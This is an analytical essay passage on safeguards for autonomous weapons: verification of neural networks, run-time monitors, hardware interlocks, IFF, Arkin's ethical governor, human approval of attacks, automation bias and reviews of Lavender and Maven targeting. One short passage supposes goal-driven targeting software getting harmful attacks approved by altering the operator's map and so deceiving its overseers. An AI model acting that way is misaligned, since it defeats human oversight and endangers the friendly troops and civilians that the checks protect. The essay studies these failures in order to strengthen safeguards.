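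An army can therefore make the supplier responsible for the proof. Englert and colleagues would rather nobody built lethal autonomous weapons, but they recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the army would not have to trust the supplier's mathematics. It would still have to read the specification carefully. It would also have to reject safe software that nobody could prove safe, which might include the most effective software on offer.

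### What engineers can prove about neural networks

Most proofs about image classifiers concern small changes to a single picture. Engineers take a picture that the network labels correctly and try to prove that the label would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to a small amount. They cannot test every altered picture, so their tools calculate the range of scores the network could give them.

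For example, suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels with brightness $x$ and $y$, and labels the picture "friendly" when this score is positive:

$$m = \max(0,\;2x-y) - 0.3$$

If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2x-y$ is at least 0.5 and the score $m$ is at least 0.2. Because the lowest possible score is positive, this proves that every picture in the range gets the same label. If it had been negative, the tool would have split the range into smaller pieces and tried again, or looked for a picture that changed the label.

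Researchers hold a yearly competition for such tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

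The tools can handle networks of a useful size, but the properties they check are modest. In one set of cases, they checked whether a robot's vision network would still recognise an object after its camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set used networks trained to resist small changes to pictures. One network, trained to withstand changes to each pixel of about 3 per cent of its full range, labelled 57 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and engineers could prove that the label would survive such changes for only 35 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of less than 1 per cent, labelled 84 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, so training for this kind of robustness can greatly reduce accuracy.

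A proof like this would apply only to pictures very close to those the engineers already had. When a friendly soldier turns sideways, many pixels change by far more than 3 per cent, so the proof would not cover the new view.

Proofs are more informative when a network's inputs are a few measurements. The competition included 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole ranges of flight situations. It is harder to write such requirements for recognizing a friendly soldier, because no one has found a similarly small set of measurements that identifies one.

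Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or left out a counterexample they should have supplied. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, and rounding could change whether a borderline picture is labelled friend or enemy. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for the tools to produce proofs that other programs could check.

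Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of 20 fragments, so nobody can check them one at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with open models of up to about 2 billion parameters and had to analyse each layer separately, because verification tools cannot yet handle a whole model. They proved limits on how far a simplified stand-in for part of the model could differ from the original, which is much less than proving what a model would order a drone to do.

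Some of the properties an army would want to prove may also be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the next word predicted by GPT-2, a small early language model, in 21 per cent of cases. If an army puts a general-purpose model in charge of weapons, any guarantees will have to come from outside the model.

### A monitor and a simpler controller

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one built-in limit, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has verified with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the machine gets close to an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for machines that learn, because no combination of testing and proof before deployment can anticipate everything the machines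 will encounter.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a related system saved a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system then automatically rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

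Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when the main controller changes. This would greatly help an army that updates its drones' software every two weeks.

The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Suppose that a quadcopter must not cross a boundary, and that it flies at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and can brake at rate $b$. It needs a distance of

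$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 20 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 50 metres. If a tailwind or a damaged rotor halves the braking, the drone needs 90 metres, and a monitor that steps in at 50 will let it overshoot by 40. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for this with a wider margin, but the drone then loses the use of more ground near the boundary.

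A newer system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft gets closer to a limit, rather than taking over all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it in 14 scenarios over five flights on a modified F-16. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force, and the system enforced them every time. By the rule of three, 14 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. The case for Guardrails therefore rests mainly on the mathematical proof, and the flights serve as a check on the proof's assumptions.

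Monitors can enforce only limits that engineers can define using what the machine measures. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of keeping a wingman aircraft at least 30 metres from its leader. An armed jet with this limit would be unlikely to ram the pilot beside it, but it could still shoot at the pilot from farther away. A second rule could stop it from firing towards the leader's reported position, but this would protect the pilot only if the report was correct.

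The backup controller also needs a safe action to take. An aircraft close to the ground can pull up, and a gun can usually hold its fire, but if a warship's gun does so during a missile attack, the crew may die.

### Limits built into the hardware

Some limits work no matter what the software does. A mechanical stop, for example, is a block of steel that keeps a turret from turning past a set angle. As long as the stop holds, the barrel cannot point into the blocked sector, even if an enemy has taken over the computer.

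The guns at Lohatla stood in a line, so if they faced straight ahead, the neighbouring crews were at 90 degrees to the direction of fire. Stops limiting each barrel to 60 degrees either side of straight ahead would have kept it pointing at least 30 degrees away from them. But each gun could then have covered only a third of the horizon, leaving the rest open to enemy aircraft. On a vehicle, the blocked sector also turns with the hull, so a turn can put soldiers who were safe in front of the gun.

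A separate arming circuit adds a second switch, with its own control, between the power supply and the gun or warhead. The weapon cannot fire unless both switches close. Many artillery fuzes use the same principle and arm only after sensing both the jolt of firing and the spin of the shell. If each switch sticks closed on one mission in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will stick on one mission in 100 million. But suppose that 1 per cent of the failures have a cause that affects both switches, such as water in a shared connector. The chance that both stick is then about

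$$(10^{-4})^2 + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or one in a million, which is 100 times worse. Nor does the second switch protect anyone once the weapon is armed, and a crew that expects an attack may leave it armed all day. In combat, it delays the first shot and is one more part that can fail and leave the weapon useless.

Geographic limits confine a weapon's attacks to a set area. Software usually enforces them, so they depend on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the estimate by 2 kilometres, the permitted area shifts by 2 kilometres too. A limit may also become unsuitable if the army sends the weapon somewhere new. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review an approved autonomous weapon again if its intended surroundings or targets change substantially.

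A timer that cuts power to a drone's motors works without data on the drone's location. At 20 metres a second, a drone with a five-minute timer can get no more than 6 kilometres from its launch point in still air, or 9 kilometres with a tailwind of 10 metres a second. It can still attack friendly soldiers within that distance, and if it comes down with its warhead intact, it is a danger to whoever finds it. Time and area limits also help the enemy, who can escape by crossing the boundary or hiding until the time runs out.

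Limiting ammunition reduces a weapon's damage potential, the harm it can do before someone stops it or it runs out. A faulty gun that fires 10 rounds a second can keep firing for 50 seconds with 500 rounds but only five seconds with 50. The smaller load might run out before anyone could reach a stop button, though even one round can kill. It could also run out during an enemy attack, and the crew would have to reload under fire. Limiting each weapon does little to limit a fleet, since 2,000 drones with one warhead each still carry 2,000 warheads.

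### Identification friend or foe

Limits on where a weapon can fire protect friendly soldiers and vehicles only while they stay outside the area it can fire into. Identification friend or foe (IFF), which the Patriot crews used, can protect them wherever they are. The weapon sends a signal, and a transponder on the friendly soldier or vehicle uses a secret key to compute the correct reply. Engineers can connect the weapon's IFF receiver to its firing circuit and prove that the weapon never fires while it is receiving a valid reply from the target's direction. This is probably the closest they can get to proving that it never fires at a friendly soldier.

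The proof does not cover a friend who fails to reply. The transponder may have lost power, as the British Tornado's probably had in 2003, or it may have the wrong codes, or an enemy may be jamming it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 aircraft in an area are friendly and that 2 per cent of friendly transponders fail. The share of silent aircraft that are friendly is then

$$\frac{95 \times 0.02}{95 \times 0.02 + 5} \approx 0.28$$

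If a weapon attacked every aircraft that sent no transponder reply, more than a quarter of its targets would be friendly, even though 98 per cent of the transponders worked. Civilians have no military transponders.

An enemy with a captured transponder could be safe from the weapon until the army changed its keys. Enemies can also try to locate friendly forces by their transponders' replies, so a hiding unit may prefer to switch its transponders off. Each soldier on foot would have to carry a transponder and keep it charged. An enemy beside a friendly soldier might also be protected if the weapon could not tell which one had replied.

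### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the prototype that vetoes unlawful attacks, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It stores the laws of war and the rules of engagement as logical statements, some of which forbid attacks and some of which require them. It allows an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one requires it. It then searches for a weapon and a release point that keep collateral damage acceptably low.

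Arkin and two colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack because one of its rules protected cultural sites. When the drone found a convoy near a hospital and an apartment building, the governor picked a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed people in a taxi. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers who submit such projects get little or no feedback, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use the design.

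The main objection is that the governor depends on the same perception it is supposed to check. It allows an attack only if the robot has identified the target with enough confidence. If the classifier labels a friendly soldier as an enemy with 99 per cent confidence, the governor lets the robot fire. Arkin and his colleagues described accurate identification as a major assumption of their work, though they believed engineers would eventually achieve it.

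Suppose the classifier mistakes a friend for an enemy in one encounter in 1,000. A governor that relies on the same classifier will stop none of the resulting attacks, unless they break another rule. Adding an independent source of information, such as IFF, that caught nine out of ten of the mistakes would cut the rate to one in 10,000.

The objection is much weaker for rules about places. The governor can get the location of a cemetery from a map, so it can block an attack there even if the classifier is wrong about who is present. A no-fire zone around the operator could work the same way, even against a goal-driven attack, as long as the software could not edit the map or falsify the robot's position.

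Melo and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea, in which a "judge" program checks each of an AI system's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A programmer could write one in a few lines to keep a gun from firing into a particular square on a map, but nobody knows how to write one that will always recognise a friendly soldier.

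## Human approval before each attack

If an army cannot write a program that recognises every friendly soldier, it can have a person check each proposed target before the weapon can fire. This is known as keeping a human in the loop.

According to Scharre, the C-RAM guns that defend bases against rockets and mortars need an operator's approval before each shot. Radars track the incoming rounds, and software marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. The operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator is there to handle situations the designers did not foresee.

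### What the operator needs

In a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava says that human review works only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence, authority and independence to detect a mistake and override it. For a weapon, human approval also requires a working radio link and a firing mechanism that cannot act without that approval.

The operator's information is most useful when it comes from outside the machine. If the operator sees only the image that the classifier got wrong, the same smoke or odd camera angle may well mislead the operator too. A map of friendly positions or a radio call to a nearby unit would give the operator a much better chance of noticing the mistake.

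*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in which such information was probably scarce. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising targets in images, picked out a nearby vehicle that the Americans had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm.

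The operator also needs enough time to use the information, and real permission to refuse. A lieutenant who has to justify every refusal to a colonel, but never an approval, will tend to approve. The weapon also has to hold its fire if the link fails, because otherwise approval isn't really a condition of firing. An interlock should enforce this, because a rule inside the targeting software is only as reliable as that software.

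Approval can also go out of date. Scharre recounts that in April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. The officer steering it got a clear picture from its camera only 12 seconds before impact. The picture showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Approval before launch would not have protected the church, which survived because someone could still change the weapon's course.

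### Which failures approval can stop

Approval is most useful when software labels a friendly vehicle an enemy, because a person may recognise the mistake. It did not stop Patriot batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre argues that the crews still limited the damage, because they could halt the system once they realised something was wrong. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have shot down far more of them in the war.

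The most dependable benefit of approval may be that it limits a failure to a single attack. If software started labelling every friendly truck an enemy, an autonomous gun could keep attacking trucks until it ran out of ammunition. An operator who had to approve each attack might approve one, learn of the mistake and refuse the next. Approval protects a fleet less, because if 200 operators receive the same kind of wrong proposal in the same minute, many may approve it before news of the first mistake reaches them.

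A person who must approve each attack can reject an absurd target produced by a software fault, such as a point inside the operator's own base, but approval does not protect against a mechanical fault in the gun. An approval button would probably not have saved the soldiers at Lohatla, because a barrel can swing away from its target after the crew approves firing. If the gun had required new approval for each burst, the crew could at least have withheld it after the first.

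An enemy who takes over a weapon may also be able to forge approvals. People are better than machines at resisting false orders. Scharre points out that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces may well dismiss it as a trick, but software lacks the common sense to do so. An operator may still approve an attack, however, if the enemy's false data look plausible.

A weapon that has lost contact with its operator cannot get approval for a new attack. But the operator cannot call off an attack already under way, even if a last-mile drone has locked on to the wrong vehicle.

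Goal-driven software that needs approval could still get a harmful attack approved by changing what the operator sees, for example by leaving a friendly unit off the map. If the same software proposes targets and draws the map, the operator is checking its proposals against information it produced.

### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are friendly. If the operator catches each friendly target with probability $c$, the expected number of approved attacks on friends is

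$$20(1-c)$$

An operator who catches 90 per cent lets two of the 20 through on average, and a hurried one who catches 50 per cent lets 10 through. Both are much better than attacking all 20, but neither is close to a guarantee. Even at 90 per cent, the chance of catching all 20 is only 12 per cent, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching them all, the operator would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of catching each one.

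Checking can also block attacks on real enemies. Suppose the careful operator wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the 980 enemy targets, or 98. With the 18 friendly targets that the operator catches, that makes 116 refusals, only 16 per cent of them correct. A commander who saw that most refusals had let an enemy go might press the operator to refuse less often, even though the refusals had also prevented 18 attacks on friendly targets.

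### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, is a major reason to doubt that operators will catch 90 per cent of mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they tried to identify 10 partly hidden aircraft, with seven or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

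Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI switched most often, after 25 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had done well while practising also switched less.

Participants were more likely to follow advice when the researchers said the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", although this label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Operators may therefore check a system less if their army tells them how thoroughly it has been tested. But some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

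Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These trials included many in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after allowing for differences such as age and background in AI.

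The cadets also switched to the adviser's answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, whereas the public treated the two advisers almost the same. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to switch.

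Rejecting a machine's correct advice can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets were not under fire, and they gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. An operator who sees the machine's proposal first may be easier to sway. Even people who decide first can change their minds too readily. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them, even though its disagreement was random.

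People seem less prone to automation bias when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that did not find the bias gave experts tasks that suited their work, and three other studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of it.

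Soldiers have far more at stake than online workers, but they are often exhausted. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve performance even when participants were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in war, no participant reported following the machine blindly, and several said they distrusted its morals. This is weak evidence against automation bias, because people who rely too much on a machine may not realise it.

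### Reviews that last seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. A source quoted in an extract published by Longreads (2024) said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. Fortune (2024) says that the list reportedly reached 37,000 people and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate, but notes that the sources were anonymous and it could not verify their accounts.

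If one in 10 of those 37,000 entries was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target was male would not have removed any of the men among them. At 20 seconds per entry, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israeli military denies the account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that decisions were made in seconds were probably wrong, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

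Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly compatible and asks what analysts did after the machine's initial analysis. The military's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they said happened in practice, so both could be largely true. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the checks were as brief as reported, it was probably because of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. Records of review times and rejected targets would help settle the question.

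Concerns about hurried reviews came up again in the 2026 war against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. They used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

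*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. Both statements could be right, since a person can make a final decision very quickly. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long each review took, because many teams would have worked at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

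On the first day of that war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor reports that US officials confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that accounts of the strike blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. If those accounts are right, extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check how old the intelligence was or follow up the warnings.

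### Approval as a formality

Critics of approval argue that it becomes a formality when attacks come quickly enough. If $\lambda$ proposals arrive each hour and a proper check takes $t$ hours, the number of reviewers needed is at least

$$k = \lambda t$$

An army that received 1,000 proposals an hour and spent five minutes checking each one would need about 83 people reviewing targets without a break. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a CSET report on Maven that describes a similar goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, though not all of these would be decisions to attack. A commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. In a 20-person team that shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds.

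Hiring more reviewers would offset the staff reductions that make such software attractive. CSET says that a 20-person team using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Commanders notice delays every day but may rarely see a robot attack their own side, so they will be tempted to shorten the checks. Jamming adds to the pressure by cutting the communications link needed for approval. If an operator approves every request, the review does little to prevent accidents, though the army can still blame the operator when one happens.

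Faster software could also improve the checks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, and adds that people can use it to check labels applied by AI. If software gathers in seconds what used to take analysts hours, the analysts could use the saved time to look for mistakes, but commanders could also use it to attack more targets. Feldstein complained that leaders in the Iran war had confused speed and scale with victory, which suggests that they mostly used the time to attack more targets.

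### Training, screens and planted errors

Training is one way to keep operators from approving attacks without thinking. Scharre wants armies to train operators to exercise judgement and to hold them responsible for what the weapon does. The West Point results fit this advice, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove training caused the difference. The cadets had also done much better than the public in the practice rounds.

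Training may not be enough if the software is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the example of 1,000 targets, suppose better software cuts the number of friendly targets from 20 to five, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only half of them. The operator would then approve 2.5 friendly targets on average, slightly more than the previous two.

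Designers can change the screen so that the operator has to do some independent checking. They could show the raw picture and have the operator identify the object before revealing the machine's answer, much as the experimenters did. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations of the machine's reasoning can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. Independent checking takes time, however, so a better screen cannot make a three-second review adequate.

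Armies could also measure how well the checks work by planting errors. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An army could add 50 known friendly targets to the 1,000 real proposals, with a separate lock to stop any weapon firing at them. If the operator caught 45, the true catch rate would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. Even an operator who caught all 50 might miss up to 6 per cent of such errors, by the rule of three.

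The planted targets would also keep operators more alert, because friendly targets would make up nearly 7 per cent of those proposed for attack instead of 2 per cent. The planted targets would have to look like the software's real mistakes, or operators would learn to spot them and miss the others. Using them would meet Srivastava's requirement that a safeguard be counted only once someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. This seems the best of these proposals, because a commander could see the catch rate falling and slow the attacks before a friendly unit was hit.

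Planted errors only test for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. These checks come too late for the first victims but could prevent a second attack based on the same mistake.

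### Centaur teams

Scharre replies more broadly that armies can use people and machines together. In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he started a form of chess played by teams of people and computers, which enthusiasts call centaurs. The person handled strategy while the computer checked for blunders, and Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams played better than a person or a computer alone.

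In a military centaur team, the machine can also check the person. Ramos, who authorised the shots that wounded two fellow Rangers in 2009, thinks the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. Ramos still wants a person to make the decision, particularly in close combat among civilians, where a figure in a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to fire.

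Scharre acknowledges a weakness in the chess comparison. When players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human added nothing and might even introduce mistakes. Scharre expected computers to improve until people added nothing however long they had for a move, and chess programs have since come close to that point.

An operator can still be useful when the software is better at identifying targets than the operator alone, because the operator only has to catch some of its mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly proposes attacking a friend in 2 per cent of cases, and the operator catches half of these. Together they attack a friend in only 1 per cent of cases. But the operator needs time to look, and Scharre accepts that when many missiles or rockets arrive at once, there may not be time to approve each shot.

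## Human supervision and the power to stop

A weapon with a human in the loop needs its operator to approve its attacks, so it stops attacking if the operator falls asleep. A weapon with a human on the loop keeps attacking unless its supervisor notices a problem and intervenes, and the first sign of a problem may be an attack on the wrong target. Scharre argues that a supervisor can limit the damage from a failure but cannot necessarily prevent it.

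If a weapon is slow to reach its target, the supervisor may be able to prevent even the first wrong attack. For example, a missile that takes a minute to arrive and can still change course gives the supervisor a minute to look at the target, whereas a burst of gunfire leaves almost no time.

### Damage potential

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential (the harm it can do before it stops) depends on the type of weapon and target, the weapon's range and ammunition, how quickly it attacks and how long people take to correct it. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

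The number of wrong attacks, $D$, is roughly

$$D = \min(M,\; rT), \qquad T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}}$$

where $M$ is the number of attacks the weapon has ammunition for, $r$ is how often it attacks, and $T$ is the time people need to notice the failure, decide what to do and transmit a stop command.

Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every 5 seconds, and its supervisor takes 25 seconds to notice, 10 to decide to stop it and 5 to get the command through. In those 40 seconds the weapon makes 8 wrong attacks, or 6 if it carries only 6 missiles. An instant radio link would prevent only one of the 8, but noticing the problem in 10 seconds instead of 25 would prevent 3. Designers may therefore prevent more wrong attacks with a clearer display than with a faster radio.

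If fifty weapons had the same fault and one command stopped them all after 40 seconds, they would already have made 400 wrong attacks. If the supervisor instead had to stop them one at a time, 10 seconds apart, starting at 40 seconds, and each had ammunition for 20 attacks, only six would be stopped before running out, and the fleet would make 958 of a possible 1,000 wrong attacks. A command that stops every weapon at once is worth having, but an enemy who learned to forge it could disarm the whole fleet.

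### Four anti-radar weapons

Scharre compares four weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and software to find radars. He asks what would happen if the software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Possible wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | To attack a known or likely radar | About 4½ minutes | One per missile, near the intended target |
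| Harpy, a loitering munition | To attack radars somewhere in a wide area | Over 2½ hours | One per munition, anywhere in that area |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Whether to attack each radar it finds | Hours | One per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Where to send it | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM and a Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy has more than 30 times as long to find a wrong one. It may also be impossible to recall. If an army launched a Harpy every 10 minutes and then discovered a fault, it could cancel the next launch but might still have 15 in the air. If it launched HARMs at the same rate, it would have at most one in the air.

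The two drones could have identical airframes, missiles and software, except that the semi-autonomous one needs an operator's approval to attack. The operator could therefore stop it after one wrong attack, whereas the fully autonomous drone could go on to attack another radar, perhaps hundreds of miles away.

Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because nobody can recover it. A drone can return, so a government might send one to patrol a border during a crisis. Scharre warns that a fully autonomous drone on such a patrol could start the fighting by attacking a real enemy radar that its commanders had wanted to leave alone. The attack would be an unintended engagement even though the software had identified the target correctly.

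### Simultaneous failure and mass fratricide

Weapons with identical software can all fail together, as the F-22s did at the date line, so Scharre wants armies to add up the potential damage from all the identical weapons they have in operation at once. The worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces because of a hack, an enemy trick, a software error or unexpected surroundings.

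There is no confirmed case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons, but unarmed machines have failed together. In May 2025 more than a dozen US Navy drone boats running Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, did not follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping was a fairly harmless way to fail, though personnel spent the night towing boats to shore. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the warning from the Wall Street Journal.

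Machines that follow one another can also spread a mistake. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes how Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours to mark their place in a queue for targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that only loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

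An army could reduce the risk by loading new software onto only a few weapons at first. If five of the 50 weapons in the earlier example had the faulty version, they would make 40 wrong attacks instead of 400.

An army could also adapt the "circuit breakers" that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly. US regulators introduced them after the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes in May 2010, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Scharre points out that no regulator can halt a war, so armies would have to build safeguards of their own. If each of 50 weapons paused after three attacks until a supervisor told it to continue, they would make at most 150 wrong attacks before anyone intervened. But a gun defending a ship might pause while a fourth missile was approaching.

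### Watching for a rare failure

Supervisors have to notice a failure before they can stop it, and people are bad at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem after radar operators in the Second World War became worse at detecting signals during long watches. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time and its relation to vigilance performance* reports that the decline was most prominent after 30 minutes of a two-hour task, and that later researchers found it could begin within five minutes. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models* reports that the decline typically comes in the first 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it occurs in the first 15.

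*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent during half an hour of monotonous work. At that rate, a supervisor who caught 80 per cent of failures at the start of a shift would catch 68 per cent half an hour later. The decline could well be worse with a reliable weapon, since a soldier might watch it for months without seeing it fail. Regular breaks may help, but they require more supervisors, and each replacement needs time to understand the situation.

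### How long people take to regain control

Research on partly automated cars shows how quickly people can act once they are alerted. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a dangerous event. The averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

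Drivers holding a device such as a phone took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning, and were one second faster the second time they took over. A weapon's supervisor would probably also benefit from free hands, an audible alarm and practice.

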